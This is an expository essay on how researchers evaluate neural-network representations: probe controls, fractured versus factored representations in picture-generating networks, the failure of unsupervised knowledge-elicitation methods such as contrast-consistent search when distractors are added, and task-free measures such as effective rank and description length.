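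A control is more informative when it targets the shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes reported in the main text did better than their controls.

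### The same picture from two different networks

Two networks can do the same task perfectly but organise it in different ways, and controls for probes don't solve this larger problem. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones would have offspring. A small network generates each image by taking the position of a pixel and returning its colour. The image therefore shows the network's output for every possible input, and a similar picture can be drawn for each neuron.

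Kumar and colleagues took the skull network's architecture, gave it new random weights, and trained it by SGD to draw the same skull. The two skulls look identical, but the networks represent them differently. In the original, bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the patterns are irregular, and the two halves match only at the output, after 12 layers. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth, while such changes in the trained network distort the picture.

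The researchers call the second kind of organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle what should be treated as one regularity, and entangled because things that should vary independently affect one another. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*. The researchers suspect that large language models' representations are fractured too, despite the models' good benchmark scores.

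These two networks perform identically on every test of the original task, so performance on that task can't fully measure the quality of their representations. A defender of the task-relative view can reply that the networks differ on other tasks, such as learning to draw the skull with its mouth open. Kumar and colleagues' reasons for caring about fracture (generalisation, creativity and continual learning) all concern such tasks. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this as the difference between representations that match only on observed data and those that also match under intervention.

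Two of the original authors later tested the idea. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, built a network by hand that computes the absolute value of x as

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

and trained others by SGD to produce the same function. They then fine-tuned every network on positive values of x only, first towards a line with a quarter of the slope and then back again, for 20 rounds. The hand-built network still did fairly well on negative values, while the trained ones forgot them much faster. Bred picture networks had the same advantage over trained ones.

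The hand-built network had an advantage only when the slope changed in small steps, and lost it when the researchers replaced the new slope with an unrelated sawtooth. The bred network also forgot badly when they painted an X on one side of the skull. Lehman and Stanley also point out that many unified representations can fit the same data. Between −1 and 1, the absolute value function looks like part of a repeating triangle wave. A network organised around the wave might adapt easily to a new frequency but not to a new slope. So the usefulness of a well-organised representation still depends on the later task.

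Lehman and Stanley found that fine-tuning did more than move a single weight back and forth. Most of the new pictures came from changing one weight in the bred network, which could have made the test too easy for it. Adding spare neurons also increased forgetting, even though the original weight was still there. Bred networks kept their advantage on two sets of targets from an image-editing model, but some of the targets the researchers tried worked better than others.

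Gradient descent does not always produce fractured networks. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained networks to generate pictures, repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, and found networks that were partly factored. This worked best at a particular depth for each picture. To score a network, they changed one weight at a time, asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object, and calculated the share of weights that passed. Networks pruned with three standard methods scored zero. The score also counts weights that pass only because they have almost no effect.

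In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues trained an autoencoder to reconstruct a network's activations, and changed the network's objective so that it learned both to do its task and to make its activations easy to reconstruct. On a butterfly picture, this produced more regular neurons with nearly the same output. On division modulo 97, a small transformer reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth as many steps as with weight decay alone, comparing the median of eight runs for each method. This count excludes the autoencoder's training steps.

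Evidence of fracture in language models is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but got the total of chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. They infer that it used different algorithms for the two sums, but a single unreliable algorithm could also give these answers. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama uses ordinary addition for calendar arithmetic, which suggests that newer models may reuse one method across subjects.

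### Tasks that nobody has chosen yet

People who pretrain a language model don't know most of the tasks it will be used for. They usually average its scores over a set of benchmarks, which weights the tasks without justifying the weights. They also may not know whether later users will probe the representation or fine-tune the model, and that choice can change which model does better. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the next-token model did better than the masked model when probed for English parts of speech, but worse after fine-tuning.

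The two rankings can differ without either being wrong, because fine-tuning can change every weight in the network and so allows a much larger set of predictors than a probe on frozen vectors does. Anyone claiming that one objective produces better representations therefore needs to specify whether they mean better when frozen or better after fine-tuning. The frozen score is more relevant to claims about how training organised the representation, because fine-tuning can reorganise it.

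### When nobody supplies the labels

Some methods look for a feature without any labels, and for these the salience of a feature can matter more than whether a probe could decode it. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced, tries to find what a language model knows. It takes a question and adds "yes" to make one text, x⁺, and "no" to make another, x⁻. A probe p then learns to minimise

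[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalizes probabilities for a statement and its negation that don't add up to one, and the second penalizes probabilities near one half. The hope was that few features other than truth would satisfy both.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, show that both terms of the loss can be zero for any yes-or-no property of the questions. If the property is h, equal to 0 or 1, this happens when p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The loss therefore can't favour truth over, say, whether the question mentions a cat, so what the probe finds depends on the activations and the probe's implicit bias.

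They then tested this on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using film reviews. On ordinary prompts, CCS, principal component analysis and clustering all separated positive reviews from negative ones. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, all three methods fell to 50% accuracy on sentiment. Principal component analysis and clustering separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. Many CCS probes did the same, and which ones did depended only on their starting weights.

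A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a plot of the leading principal components, the activations split first by Alice's opinion and then, within each group, by sentiment, so sentiment was still represented but was no longer the most salient feature. With an instruction-tuned model, the result was equally clear only when Alice's opinion was more emphatic.

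Later methods have the same weakness. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) added distracting features to mathematics problems. A sycophancy feature lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while a tense feature usually changed it by less than 2. On political statements, where the target was factual correctness, every method except ensembles of principal-component probes followed political leaning more closely. The researchers suggest that sycophancy is more salient to the model than tense. Measuring each feature's share of the variance beforehand would test this explanation, whereas inferring salience from the methods' failures would be circular.

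"Salient" can also have a looser meaning in this literature. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge which of two poems was better, with a hidden rule that the better poem mentions the sun. The method did no better than guessing. The paper's explanation is that the concept was not salient, meaning that the model's concept of a good poem is unrelated to the sun, though mentions of the sun could still account for plenty of the variance in its representations.

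The salience of a feature may also affect ordinary performance. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) reports that when models' representations separate strongly by language, the models fail to recall facts in one language that they learned in another. It proposes that language identity dominates the representations when it is easy to detect and helps with the training task. A probe that tests for a fact in only one language would miss this problem.

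### Measures that claim to need no task

Several measures promise to rate a representation without reference to a task. *Effective rank* estimates how many directions a representation really uses. If σₖ are its singular values and pₖ is each one's share of their sum, a common version is

effective rank = exp( −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ )

For (3a, b), the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the effective rank is about 1.75. The effective rank is the same for (a, 3b), so it doesn't show which feature is salient. Two coordinates of noise with equal variance would score 2, the maximum.

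*RankMe* (2022) found that, among image models trained without labels by the same method, those with higher-rank representations tended to classify better. But high rank was necessary but not sufficient for good classification, and the paper warns against using it to compare different methods, so it can't be used to compare training objectives here. For example, the version of joint embedding that Van Assel and colleagues analysed forces all directions to have equal variance, so it gets the highest possible rank whatever it learns.

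*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) trained 108 small language models that differed in size, amount of training text and training settings. It measured the effective rank of the matrix of output word vectors, not of the activations, and concluded that rank is "predictive but not deterministic" of performance. The rescaling described earlier can change this rank without changing any prediction, so a tight link between rank and performance would be surprising.

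Fewer dimensions can also go with better performance. Sheppard and colleagues cite earlier findings that the effective dimension of a network's activations drops sharply around the time it starts to solve unseen arithmetic problems. One likely reason is that a network with a single task can discard whatever that task doesn't need, while a general image model has to serve many tasks. The measures of dimension also differ in what they count. The months lie on a circle, which is a one-dimensional curve but takes up at least two directions.

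*Description length* avoids some of these problems but needs labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. In one version, the receiver retrains a probe as the labels arrive, and the total is roughly

Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ given hᵢ, by a probe trained on the earlier labels)

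A representation that makes the labels easy to learn gives a short total. Representations with similar final accuracy can have different totals, but the total also depends on the task, the kind of probe and the number of labels.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, plot a probe's loss against the number of labels, which shows why the choice of that number matters. Suppose one representation reaches a loss of 0.5 after 100 labels and never improves, while another has a loss of 0.9 after 100 labels and 0.1 after 1,000. The first looks better if the test stops at 100 labels, but only the second can serve an application that needs a loss below 0.2. The paper therefore sets a target loss and proposes two measures, both of which still require a task: the number of labels needed to reach the target, and the sum of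 how far the loss exceeds it along the way.

| Measure | Needs labels? | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | No | Later tasks need many directions, and a simple readout will use them |
| Description length | Yes | A task, a kind of probe and a number of labels |
| Labels needed to reach a target loss | Yes | A task, a kind of probe and a target |
| Share of weights that preserve the picture | No | Later tasks resemble the changes that a judge finds acceptable |
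| Share of variance a feature explains | Yes, for that feature | A set of inputs, and that the scale of each direction matters |

The last row is the measure of salience that Lampinen and colleagues used. It requires someone to name a feature and choose the inputs, but it doesn't test whether the feature is useful. It is therefore suitable for studying what an objective organises a representation around, but not for ranking objectives by quality.

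A feature's salience can also be unstable. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) trained small autoencoders on random inputs and found that the similarities between their representations kept drifting as training continued and varied with the starting weights. These changes did not affect what the networks could do. If larger models drift in the same way, salience measured at one checkpoint of one training run could reflect chance as well as the objective.
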